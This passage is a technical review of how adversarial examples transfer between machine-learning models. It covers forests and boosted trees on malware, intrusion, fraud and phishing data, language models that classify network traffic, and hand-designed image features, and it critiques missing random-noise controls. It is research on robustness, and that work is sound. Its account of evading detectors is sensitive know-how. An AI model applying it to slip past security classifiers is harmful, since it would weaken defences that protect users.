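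Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient, did far more damage. It reduced average accuracy on the phishing data to 36.2% for XGBoost and 79.3% for the forest. The forest did worse than XGBoost on the UNSW-NB15 network traffic data, at 18.4% compared with 29.9%, so averaging does not make forests reliably robust.

Rajhans and Khawarev describe ZOO's changes to XGBoost's inputs as effectively random. If so, the phishing experiment in effect tested XGBoost against random noise, which it withstood. But when a small change to a feature leaves the score exactly the same, ZOO estimates a gradient of zero and does not move the feature, so many of the inputs may not have changed.

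### Changing only a few features

FGSM normally moves every feature, so it can flip any test on a path. An attacker who controls only some features can flip only the tests that use them. If a path has ten tests and a change flips each one with probability 10%, the change reroutes 65% of inputs. If the attacker controls the features used in only four of those tests, it reroutes 34%.

Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, made adversarial examples on a network under this kind of restriction. The attack could not touch facts such as a customer's credit history, and it changed the other features one at a time until the network's output was wrong. They tried 500 inputs from each of three data sets. These are the success rates in percent:

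| Data | Features | Average number changed | Network (source) | Boosted trees | Forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 52 | 2.3 | 98.2 | 38.3 | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| Intensive-care patients | 126 | 3.5 | 94.4 | 27.0 | 20.4 | 23.6 |
| Airbnb listings | 157 | 5.3 | 99.8 | 14.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 |

Most of the examples did not transfer, although Mathov and colleagues consider these transfer rates high. Some of the successes may be ordinary mistakes, since the paper does not report how often the target models were wrong on the same inputs before the attack. The rates are highest for loans, where the target models were least accurate. Given one customer who defaulted and one who repaid, these models ranked the defaulter as riskier only 69% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

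The Airbnb models predict the logarithm of a listing's price, and an attack succeeds if the prediction is off by more than 0.75, or roughly a factor of two. Based on the target models' mean squared errors, and assuming the errors are normally distributed, about 1% to 5% of clean predictions would be off by that much. Most of the 14% to 21% success rate must therefore come from the attack.

The success of a transferred attack depends heavily on which features it changes. When Mathov and colleagues chose features by their importance to the target model rather than to the network, the success rate on the single tree for intensive-care patients rose from 23.6% to 60.5%. A tree ignores changes to features that it doesn't test, which is consistent with the DREBIN forests' resistance.

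### From a network to a malware forest

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* reports a test in which the attack could change every feature. The data come from EMBER2018, a collection of information about Windows program files, about half of them malicious. The target was a forest of 200 trees that took 30 features, such as file size and the number of text strings, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The source was a small network trained on the forest's labels for fewer than 10,000 files. This network labelled only 74% of the test files correctly.

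The table gives the percentage of all 1,195 test files that the forest mislabelled. The budget is an L-infinity limit in standard deviations:

| ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean files) | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.01 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| 0.02 | 23.2 | 19.7 |
| 0.05 | 32.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.10 | 45.4 | 36.2 |
| 0.15 | 52.9 | 43.7 |
| 0.20 | 52.7 | 45.2 |

The paper's attack success rates include the forest's errors on unmodified files. At ε = 0.01, FGSM added only 7.1 percentage points to the error rate and PGD added 4.2. At ε = 0.10, they added 33.6 and 24.4. At larger ε, the error rate under FGSM levels off just above 50%, the rate expected if the forest's output no longer depended on the file. The study didn't test random changes, so its results can't show how much of the added error required the network's gradient.

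The published figures do not support the paper's explanation that PGD adapts too closely to the network. The paper gives the forest's error rates as fractions of the network's, and these fractions imply that the network's error rate was about 66% for both attacks at every budget. If PGD had adapted more closely to the network, it should have fooled the network more often than FGSM did.

A simpler explanation is that PGD made smaller changes. They were on average 21% shorter than FGSM's in the L2 norm, and at ε = 0.10 they were about as long as FGSM's would be at 0.078. At the nearest tested budget, 0.075, FGSM produced an error of 38.9%, which is 2.7 points above PGD's 36.2% at 0.10. When both attacks had a budget of 0.10, the gap was 9.2 points.

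Rajhans and Khawarev also found PGD weaker than FGSM when they attacked a network directly, and they traced the result to the step size. They usually used ten steps of 0.01, which can't move a feature by more than 0.10 even if the budget is 0.30. With steps of 0.05, PGD became the stronger attack. The malware study used ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, so its PGD could use the full budget.

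All of these changes exist only as numbers. The researchers did not turn them back into working files, so they describe their rates as an upper bound. The earlier attack on PDFrate's forest did alter real PDF files.

### A collapse in intrusion detection

The June 2026 study *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* found much more damage with the same kind of budget. It used ACI-IoT-2023, a set of network traffic from internet-connected devices that contains harmless connections and 11 types of attack. The source was a network that the paper calls convolutional but describes as six fully connected layers. Source and forest learned from the same 985,128 connections, again with standardised features. These are their accuracies in percent on 246,283 test connections:

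| Attack | ε | Network (source) | Forest (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1 | 99.98 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5 | 26.8 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1 | 26.6 |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 49.5 | 26.6 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4 | 26.9 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3 | 26.6 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 28.7 | 28.0 |

This study and the malware study both count errors over the whole test set, so their FGSM results at ε = 0.01 are roughly comparable. The attack raised the malware forest's error by 7 points and the intrusion forest's by 73. Such a small perturbation therefore does not severely degrade every forest.

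At ε = 0.01, the forest misclassified 73.2% of the FGSM examples made on the network, while the network still labelled 95.5% of them correctly. Most of the examples that fooled the forest therefore did not fool the network, so a weakness shared by the two models cannot explain the forest's errors.

The forest probably gave almost every altered connection the same label. Harmless connections make up 26.9% of the test set, so a forest that labelled every connection harmless would have an accuracy of 26.9%. Its weighted F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms over all classes, would be 0.114. The reported F1 scores are between 0.112 and 0.118 for every attack except the strongest.

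The study attributes the problem to trees' sharp thresholds. Some of the features could make it worse, including the connection ID, source port and timestamp. If the recorded attacks took place at different times, a forest could identify them by timestamp, using thresholds that a small shift would cross. Many traffic measurements are also highly skewed.

A scaling error could produce the same pattern. If the forest was trained on unscaled features but received the altered connections in standardised units, it would classify them all alike, whatever the budget. Passing standardised connections through the same code with ε = 0 would show whether this happened.

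The forest's results under random noise would also help, but the study does not report them, although it describes a test with Gaussian noise of 0.01 to 0.1 standard deviations. Its table of recommendations lists the forest as unsuitable when the data shift in this way, which suggests that random noise also seriously harmed its performance.

### The 94% rate in card fraud

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% of adversarial examples made against logistic regression also fooled a random forest. The dataset contains 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Two of its 30 features are the transaction's time and amount. The other 28 are principal components, which are weighted combinations of the original details, used to keep those details confidential.

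The attack was FGSM with ε = 2.2, which moved every feature by 2.2 in its own units. This shifted the time by only 2.2 seconds but changed the components substantially. In the paper's example, one component moves from −0.15 to −2.35. The relative changes in time and amount are small only because those features have larger scales, but Fok and colleagues infer from them that the attack targets the components.

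The attack reduced the share of frauds that logistic regression caught from 92% to 56%, and larger values of ε had no further effect. This is unexpected, because each FGSM step on logistic regression lowers the fraud score in proportion to ε, so a large enough step should hide every fraud. Rounding could explain the result, since when the model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient can be so small that the computer stores it as zero, and FGSM then leaves the transaction unchanged.

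The forest received only the 36 frauds that had fooled logistic regression, and it missed 34 of them, or 94%. If the rounding explanation is right, these 36 were also the frauds that logistic regression classified with the least confidence. This rate is not comparable with the malware and intrusion results, which include every test item.

The forest's errors on clean data make little difference to the attack's success rate. The printed table of its clean predictions shows that it caught all 96 frauds and raised five false alarms, which contradicts the paper's other figures of 95% of frauds caught and almost no false alarms. The table's rows and columns are probably swapped, in which case the forest missed 5 of 101 frauds before any attack. Even if all five were among the 34 successes, the attack would still have fooled the forest on 29 of the other 31, which is again 94%.

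A more serious concern is that Fok and colleagues did not test random changes of the same size. Frauds make up only 0.17% of the data, and although the researchers added synthetic frauds for training, a forest probably still labels transactions as fraud only in a few small regions. Shifting 28 components by 2.2 in any direction could move a transaction out of such a region. Without a random control, the 94% doesn't show that the two models learned similar boundaries, which is what Fok and colleagues suggest.

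### Transfer among nine models for tables

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gives transfer results in both directions for nine models. Two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are foundation models for tables. These transformers were trained on large numbers of artificial tables and can label the rows of a new table without further training, given some labelled rows as context. The others are a random forest, XGBoost and five networks designed for tables.

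The attack had a distance budget of 0.5 and kept each row consistent with the rules of its table. It combined gradient steps with an evolutionary search, though only the search works on the forest and XGBoost. The study measures recall, which here is the percentage of rows in the class of interest, such as phishing addresses, that the target still recognises. A lower number means a more successful attack:

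| Source | Credit: forest | Credit: XGBoost | Phishing: forest | Phishing: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean rows) | 64.6 | 67.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 |
| Forest | 27.5 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 63.0 |
| XGBoost | 39.2 | 10.3 | 78.8 | 16.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 82.2 | 53.1 |
| TabICL | 34.8 | 36.8 | 86.5 | 61.3 |
| RLN (network) | 7.8 | 11.8 | 76.3 | 57.0 |
| VIME (network) | 6.5 | 10.2 | 80.5 | 72.9 |
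| STG (network) | 55.4 | 58.5 | 78.4 | 77.4 |

On the credit data, adversarial examples made on VIME reduced the forest's recall to 6.5%, while attacking the forest directly reduced it to 27.5%. A direct attack on a forest has no gradient to follow, so it is not always the worst case. Examples made on STG transferred poorly, but the attack had lowered STG's own recall only from 66.0% to 52.6%, so there were few successful examples to transfer.

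The forest was much more robust on the phishing data, where it still recognised at least 76% of phishing addresses whichever other model was used to craft the adversarial examples. This difference is further evidence that how vulnerable a forest is depends on the data.

Adversarial examples from the foundation models worked against the tree models but were seldom the most effective. On a third data set, of intensive-care patients, TabICL's examples lowered the forest's recall from 49.3% to 27.7% and XGBoost's from 80.4% to 56.7%. Examples from TabNet, one of the networks, lowered the forest's recall further, to 11.9%, but XGBoost's only to 67.4%.

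Transfer from the forest was weaker on the credit data. Its examples lowered RLN's recall from 68.1% to 40.3% and VIME's from 67.1% to 53.4%, while examples from those two networks lowered the forest's recall much more. On the phishing data, transfer between RLN and the forest was nearly symmetric, with the forest losing 19.6 points and RLN 16.6. The study compares each attack with clean data but not with random changes.

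### Language models that classify network traffic

Li included a random control in the study of language models that read each network connection as a line of text. Li changed only features that the sender controls, such as the number of packets sent. There were between 14 and 27 of these, depending on the data set. Li counted only connections that the target model had labelled correctly before the change.

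Across eight pairings of a language model with a data set, the mean success rate was 50.5% for examples made on logistic regression, 50.1% for XGBoost and 49.6% for a small network. These figures are averages over budgets of 5%, 15% and 30% of each feature's range. Individual results varied more. On traffic from smart devices, Qwen3-8B failed on 59.4% of the examples from XGBoost but only 40.4% of those from logistic regression.

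The random control suggests that the three sources had similar averages because much of their success did not depend on the source, rather than because all three found patterns that the language models also use. At a budget of 15%, changes computed on XGBoost fooled LLaMA3-8B on 60.7% of the smart-device connections, and random changes to the same features fooled it on 45.2%. About three quarters of the success therefore needed no source model. On another data set, HIKARI-2021, the rates were 12.6% and 8.9%.

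Li concludes that XGBoost picks out features that the language model relies on. The remaining gap supports this for the text format used in the main tests, but when Li presented the same features as JSON, random changes did at least as well as those from XGBoost.

The same XGBoost examples transferred unevenly to conventional models. Depending on the data set, they fooled LightGBM, another boosted-tree model, on 7.5% to 47.8% of connections, but a neural network on only 0.9% to 22.2%. An attack that changed one feature at a time usually transferred even less. It worked better than the first attack against LightGBM on only one data set, where LightGBM and XGBoost gave the same label to 98% of connections. Changes to single features seem to exploit the exact thresholds of one model, so they work on another only if its thresholds are almost the same.

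Rounding gives more direct evidence that thresholds cause the errors. Li rounded each changeable feature to steps of 5% of its range before classification, which undoes many small shifts. With a budget of 5%, rounding cut the attack success rate against LightGBM on the smart-device data from 14.8% to 5.9%. For a language model on the same data, the rate fell by only about a fifteenth.

Different training can also make trees less fragile. Rajhans and Khawarev added altered examples to XGBoost's training data for phishing, which raised its average accuracy under Square Attack from 37.2% to 75.5% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered data by only 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains from training trees against worst-case changes to their inputs. So the fragility of ordinary trees comes partly from where standard training puts the thresholds.

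### When the true answer changes

Sometimes altering an input changes two models' answers because it has changed the right answer. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (Moore, Hammerla and Watkins, 2019) presents CADEX, a method that deliberately looks for meaningful changes. It starts with a bank customer's application that a network rejects and searches for a similar one that the network would approve, so that the bank can tell the customer what to do differently. Researchers call such an altered input a counterfactual.

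Moore and colleagues trained a small network on 800 of 1,000 German loan applications and used CADEX to generate counterfactuals by changing up to 5, 7 or 10 attributes. They then trained a forest of 100 trees on the same data and repeated the comparison with 100 random seeds. On average, 86.1% of the counterfactuals also changed the forest's decision. They counted only applications on which the two models had agreed beforehand, so earlier disagreements did not inflate the rate. They did not test random changes to the same number of attributes.

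The rate is not comparable with the much lower 35.9% that Mathov and colleagues found for a forest on loan data. The two studies used different data and different limits on changes, and Mathov and colleagues did not exclude inputs that the forest had already misclassified.

Some of the counterfactuals describe a safer loan. In one example, the applicant would borrow 2,564 marks instead of 3,123 and repay them in just under 22 months instead of 24, along with a few other changes. In another, she would have been in her job for longer and would be buying a used car instead of a new one. Approving these applications may be correct, so a forest that also approves them does not necessarily share a mistake with the network.

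Other changes, such as a change of sex, should not affect the decision. For every woman the network refused, CADEX could find an approved version of her application with her sex changed to male, which Moore and colleagues take as evidence of bias. If that change alone also reversed the forest's decisions, it would show that both models had learned the same bias from the data. The study does not report rates for each attribute separately, so the 86.1% may reflect both such biases and sensible judgements about risk.

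People can usually tell by looking whether an altered digit is still a 3, but they can't check a row in a table this way. Most of the features that Mathov and colleagues changed in Airbnb listings were categorical, typically amenities, and a listing with more amenities may really be worth more. Similarly, a patient with different measurements may have a different chance of survival. A stolen card payment remains fraud whatever its recorded features, and a program remains malicious as long as it still does harm. But the altered rows in the card-fraud and EMBER2018 tests do not come from real payments or working programs, so their labels rest on the assumption that such payments and programs could exist.

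## Classifiers on hand-designed image features

Before deep networks became standard, researchers usually designed image features by hand and trained an SVM or another classical learner on them instead of on raw pixels. In January 2026, Hsain and colleagues tested whether such features protect a classifier from adversarial examples generated using a deep network. They concluded that the features give no protection, but much of their evidence comes from scores on training images that the classifiers had partly memorised.

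### Histograms of oriented gradients

A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) describes an image by the directions of its edges:

1. Convert the image to greyscale. At each pixel, take the difference in brightness between the left and right neighbours, and between the upper and lower ones. Together they give the strength and direction of the local edge.
2. Divide the image into square cells of, say, 8 × 8 pixels.
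3. Make a histogram of edge directions for each cell. Each pixel adds its edge strength to the bin for its direction.
4. Group the cells into blocks and divide the histograms in each block by the block's overall edge strength. A low-contrast photograph then gets nearly the same description as a high-contrast one.

With 8-pixel cells, six directions and one cell per block, a 64 × 64 colour image shrinks from 12,288 pixel values to 384 features.

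A perturbation crafted against a network often raises and lowers pixel values slightly in a fine pattern, so a histogram that pools 64 pixels might average it away. Several researchers have expected hand-designed features to help in this way. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) argues that small perturbations disturb SIFT descriptors, which summarise the edges around selected points, less than they disturb raw pixels. *Learning deep forest with multi-scale Local Binary Pattern features for face anti-spoofing* (2019) proposes using local binary patterns, which record which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it, to protect against attacks aimed at networks.

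In *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks*, Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023) built a bird classifier that uses both HOG and SIFT. It beat deep networks by 1% to 49% on adversarial images and by 19% to 41% on normal ones, so its advantage under attack may come largely from higher accuracy in general.

Pooling helps mainly where the image already has strong edges, because the perturbation strengthens some edge pixels and weakens others, so its effects partly cancel. A smooth area, such as clear sky, has no edges to weaken. With a budget of 4/255, two pixels can each move 0.016 in opposite directions, which creates an edge of strength 0.031. If each block is a single cell, step 4 divides the cell's histogram by its own small total and scales this faint texture up to the level of a real edge, as it would with random noise.

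Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, attacked an RBF SVM that used a variant of local binary patterns to check signatures on a uniform background. One attack made the SVM reject every genuine signature, with an average brightness change of about 10⁻⁹ on a scale from 0 to 255. None of these attacks worked after faint marks were cleared from the background. The same attack never made the SVM accept a forgery, so the changes probably made the background unlike that of any genuine signature.

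### The VGG16 experiment

Hsain and colleagues used the image network VGG16 as the source model. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 pixels and perturbed them with FGSM and ten-step PGD, at L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The targets were a three-nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree, a linear SVM and an RBF SVM, all trained on HOG features of clean images.

They tried eight settings. Seven had a budget of 4/255 and varied the cell size, the number of directions or the number of cells per block. The eighth repeated the first with a budget of 8/255.

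At 4/255, FGSM reduced the four classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1%, relative to their clean accuracy. AlexNet, which received the altered images as pixels, lost 14.4%. Hsain and colleagues consider the idea that HOG filters out the attack "strongly refuted". They also found that FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting.

### Clean scores from the training images

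These drops start from training accuracies, because Hsain and colleagues altered the same images that the classifiers had learned from. Memorisation could account for the three-neighbour classifier's whole drop in the first setting, and the paper's cross-validated accuracies for that setting make it possible to check the other classifiers too. The table puts the two sets of figures side by side, in percent:

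| Classifier | Clean, training images | Clean, cross-validated | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbours | 54.3 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 37.0 | 13.9 | 25.9 |
| Decision tree | 35.2 | 23.4 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| Linear SVM | 42.0 | 41.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 | 17.7 | 27.2 |
| RBF SVM | 74.3 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 43.2 | 13.2 | 25.8 |

Hsain and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it can be calculated from their figures. At 4/255, only the linear SVM falls clearly below its accuracy on unseen images. The tree and the RBF SVM lose only two or three points under FGSM. The RBF SVM's relative drop of 58% shrinks to 7% when the cross-validated score is the baseline.

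This baseline may understate the final models' accuracy on new images. In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on at most four fifths of the data, and Hsain and colleagues may have used even fewer images. The RBF SVM's cross-validated score is below the linear SVM's, which is unusual and may be a sign that the training sets were too small. If the final RBF SVM would get 50% on unseen images, an accuracy of 31% under attack would be a large loss. Memorisation probably also raises the scores under attack, because an altered training image may still be close to the stored original. The figures therefore don't show how much the attack would harm these classifiers on new images.

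The linear SVM gives clearer evidence because it memorised very little, with training and cross-validated scores less than a point apart. FGSM cut its accuracy by about a third, so HOG evidently did not protect it. At 8/255, FGSM also reduced the accuracy of the other three classifiers from their cross-validated scores to close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

The AlexNet baseline of 90% is also a training accuracy. AlexNet labelled 84% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy was 77% under FGSM, 7 points below the test accuracy, and 83% under PGD, 1 point below.

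Hsain and colleagues did not test random noise, even though noise alone could fill smooth cells with false edges. Their results with larger blocks fit this explanation. When a block covers 3 × 3 cells, a strong edge in one cell keeps the texture in a smooth neighbour faint after step 4. Enlarging the blocks from one cell to 3 × 3 raised the RBF SVM's accuracy under FGSM from 31.0% to 59.8% and the three-neighbour classifier's from 30.4% to 59.7%. But both classifiers' clean training scores also rose, and the tree did not improve, so part of the improvement may come from better memorisation.

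In Hsain and colleagues' table, doubling the budget multiplied the loss of accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.7, although they report that vulnerability grows disproportionately with the budget. Accuracy at 8/255 was close to chance, which may have limited further losses.

A sound test would alter only images that none of the classifiers trained on, and report each final model's clean accuracy on those images. It would include random changes of plus or minus ε at every pixel. It would also train the same learner once on raw pixels and once on HOG, because comparing an SVM on HOG with AlexNet can't separate the effect of the features from that of the learner.

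Repeated training also matters because accuracy can vary between runs. Hsain and colleagues trained a small network on HOG features twice with identical settings and got clean accuracies of 48.5% and 42.0%. In their MNIST experiment, Charles and colleagues showed the best and worst individual model alongside each average, which shows this kind of variation.

### Why FGSM did more damage than PGD

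Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits high-level features specific to VGG16, which HOG discards, while FGSM directly corrupts the edges that HOG records. They say the result reverses the usual pattern among networks, where PGD is the stronger attack.

An iterated attack that is stronger on the source isn't necessarily stronger on a target, as the test from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 showed. FGSM also harmed AlexNet, which doesn't use HOG, by 6 points more than PGD did. In the first HOG setting, the difference between the two attacks was 3 to 7 points for three of the classifiers and 12 for the RBF SVM. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require an explanation based on HOG.

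Researchers had seen the same pattern between networks years earlier. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) both suggest that it may occur because iterated attacks adapt too closely to the source network's parameters.

The number of steps may also matter, though studies disagree about how. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that iterated FGSM transferred better with fewer steps. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) found that iterated FGSM transferred better than ordinary FGSM when given enough steps, and attributes the poor transfer to too few steps. Hsain and colleagues tried only ten steps.

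The size of the changes is another possible cause, as it was for the malware forest, because PGD can change many pixels by less than the full budget. Differences in size can make comparisons between attacks misleading, as in Hafemann and colleagues' signature tests. Between networks trained on different people's signatures, a one-step attack made the target reject 60% of genuine signatures, and the iterated Carlini–Wagner attack only 7%. Hafemann and colleagues take this as confirmation that iterated attacks transfer less well, but the successful one-step changes were about three times as large.

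Hsain and colleagues don't report the lengths of their changes, but they give the average cosine between original and altered images at a budget of 8/255, which was 0.831 for FGSM and 0.832 for PGD. A change within that budget should leave a typical photograph with a cosine of about 0.998 to the original. Either the changes were far over budget or the figures describe something other than pixels, so we can't tell from these figures whether the two attacks made equally large changes.

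The 32 comparisons are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. All 28 comparisons at 4/255 use the same FGSM and PGD image sets, and the other four share a second pair of sets. If one FGSM set happened to contain larger changes, that alone could determine the outcome of every comparison at that budget.

### Attacks on sound classifiers

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested transfer to another kind of hand-designed feature. They converted recordings of everyday sounds into spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They attacked the networks AlexNet and GoogLeNet, then tried the examples on an SVM that used SURF features, a faster relative of SIFT. The table gives the SVM's error rates in percent, for two types of spectrogram:

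| Recordings | Spectrogram | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-10 | Pooled | 21.7 | 43.1 | 46.0 |
| ESC-10 | Wavelet | 20.9 | 50.0 | 43.1 |
| ESC-50 | Pooled | 39.9 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| ESC-50 | Wavelet | 39.6 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| UrbanSound8K | Pooled | 13.9 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| UrbanSound8K | Wavelet | 13.6 | 48.3 | 53.0 |

Esmaeilpour and colleagues' fooling rates include errors on clean inputs. When those errors are subtracted, FGSM's effect is 31 to 35 percentage points on UrbanSound8K but only 10 to 12 on ESC-50. Iterated FGSM caused more errors than FGSM in two of the six comparisons, so one-step attacks do not always transfer better to hand-designed features. Esmaeilpour and colleagues did not compare these errors with those from random noise of the same size.

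They also conclude that attacks on networks fool SVMs more often than attacks on SVMs fool networks, but the attacks added nearly the same amount of error in both directions. On pooled UrbanSound8K spectrograms, FGSM raised a linear SVM's error from 28.0% to 60.5% (32.5 points). An attack designed for SVMs raised GoogLeNet's error from 8.9% to 44.0% (35.1 points) and AlexNet's from 9.9% to 41.1% (31.2 points).

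### Attacks on detectors of hidden messages

The best-controlled measurement comes from steganography, which hides a message in an image through tiny changes. Detectors are built to distinguish these images from untouched ones. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018) uses the gradient of a neural network detector to adjust the hiding process until the network labels the image as untouched.

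The study then tested the images on two detectors that used hand-designed features. One used 17,000 features from Gabor filters, which respond to edges and textures of a particular direction and scale. The other used 8,000 features based on the frequency patterns in JPEG compression. None of the detectors had been trained on the test images.

Ordinary hiding served as the control, with messages of the same length in the same images. This is a closer comparison than random noise, because the control images also carry a real message. The table shows how often each detector missed the message at one of the larger message lengths, in percent:

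| Detector | Ordinary hiding | Hiding adjusted to fool the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18.7 | 99.6 |
| Gabor features | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| JPEG frequency features | 36.4 | 40.2 |

The adjustment raised the network's miss rate by 81 points, but raised the miss rates of the two detectors with hand-designed features by only 10 and 4 points. Transfer was weak, perhaps partly because the adjustment stopped as soon as it had fooled the network. With the shortest messages, those two detectors' miss rates each rose by less than 2 points.

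The study suggests that adjusting an image to fool a strong network may help preserve the statistics of an untouched image. If so, the adjusted images would be harder for any detector to recognise, even one that shares no weakness with the network.

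## Whether different learners make the same mistake

A common explanation for transfer between learners is that they share features. The argument has four steps:

1. The training data contain patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse.
2. Different learners trained on these data come to rely on the same patterns.
3. An adversarial example made on one learner reverses these patterns, so they now indicate another class.
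4. The other learners therefore mislabel the example too, and give it the same wrong label.

A transfer rate doesn't test step 4, because it counts any wrong label as a success. If a network labels an altered 3 as an 8 and a decision tree labels it as a 1, the example has transferred, but the two models probably responded to different patterns.

Experiments with only two classes can't test step 4 either. When the only digits are 8s and 9s, two models that both mislabel an 8 must both label it a 9, whatever caused the errors. Most tests on malware and card fraud have the same limitation. The best substitute evidence in those tests is an error rate well above 50%, which shows that the examples push the target towards the wrong class.

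### Wrong labels from three classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the wrong labels that different models gave to adversarial examples of all ten MNIST digits. They made the examples on a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. They then gave the examples that fooled it to two simpler models: a shallow softmax classifier, which is multi-class logistic regression, and a shallow RBF network, which scores each class by how close the image is to a learned centre.

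The softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label to 54.6% of these examples, and the RBF network gave it to 16.0%. Among the examples that the simpler model also mislabelled, the figures were 84.6% and 54.3%. Dividing one pair of figures by the other gives each model's total error, and so the full split of its answers, in percent:

| Answer | Softmax classifier | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
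| Same wrong label as the maxout network | 54.6 | 16.0 |
| Different wrong label | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Correct label | 35.5 | 70.5 |

Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained with the methods of the time all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data, so the networks share its mistakes. When the RBF network and the softmax classifier both erred, they agreed 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that even the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model. They acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

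These percentages need a baseline. Two models guessing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, but classifiers often give one wrong answer more than the others. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout network images of pure noise, 45.3% of its confident answers were 5 and none were 8. Two models that independently answered 5 this often, and spread their other answers evenly over the remaining eight digits, would agree about 24% of the time. Similar-looking digits, such as 4 and 9, would raise the baseline further.

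The softmax classifier's 84.6% is probably well above any such baseline, but the RBF network's 54.3% is harder to judge. The RBF network's average confidence in its wrong answers was also low, at 1.2% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

This experiment therefore supports step 4 for a network and logistic regression. The RBF network relies on distances, like a nearest-neighbour classifier, but it compares images with learned centres rather than stored examples. The experiment did not include a decision tree.

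### Defining a non-robust feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made step 1 precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker changes every input, within a set limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

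Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out the average under attack for a linear feature. With an L2 budget of ε, it is

(average of y · f(x)) − ε/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the data along the feature's direction. Suppose the average is 0.5 without an attack and ε is 0.5. If s is 2, the attack leaves 0.25, so the feature is robust. If s is 0.1, the attack lowers the average to −4.5, and the feature now indicates the wrong class. Non-robust linear features therefore lie along directions in which the data vary little.

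Goh looked for useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. Among the main directions of variation in the data, the fragile ones were also less useful. Combining many weak, fragile features produced a useful non-robust one, much as Ilyas and colleagues imagine. But mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one also met Ilyas and colleagues' definition, even though neither is both fragile and predictive of the label. They accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their main experiment rules them out.

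### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In that experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary images:

1. Train a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by moving one place down the list of classes, so that every aeroplane becomes a car.
3. Change the image by at most 0.5 in L2 to make the network assign it to the new class.
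4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

A person would still see aeroplanes, now labelled as cars. These are the new networks' accuracies in percent, including those for a nine-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
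| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Shifted labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The shifted labels are the better evidence, because everything a person can see in those images suggests the wrong label. A network that learned only the visible shapes would label every aeroplane a car and score close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label to 16.2%.

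With random labels, another explanation is possible, because a small change can also slightly strengthen robust patterns for the new class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier limited to ten robust linear features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set. Guessing gives 10%. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, which seems to be the figure for the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so robust features could explain a larger share of the accuracy than this comparison suggests.

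Goh's classifier is a classical learner trained on this kind of data, but its inputs included no fragile features, so its results can't show whether linear models learn them. Training a linear classifier on all the pixels of the shifted-label images would test this directly.

A related result shows that such a test would need real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) found that a linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy on two artificial classes even when an attacker has changed the training points so much that nearly all their labels are wrong. This did not happen with the real images in CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also pushes points away from their training labels, whereas Ilyas and colleagues pushed images towards their new labels.

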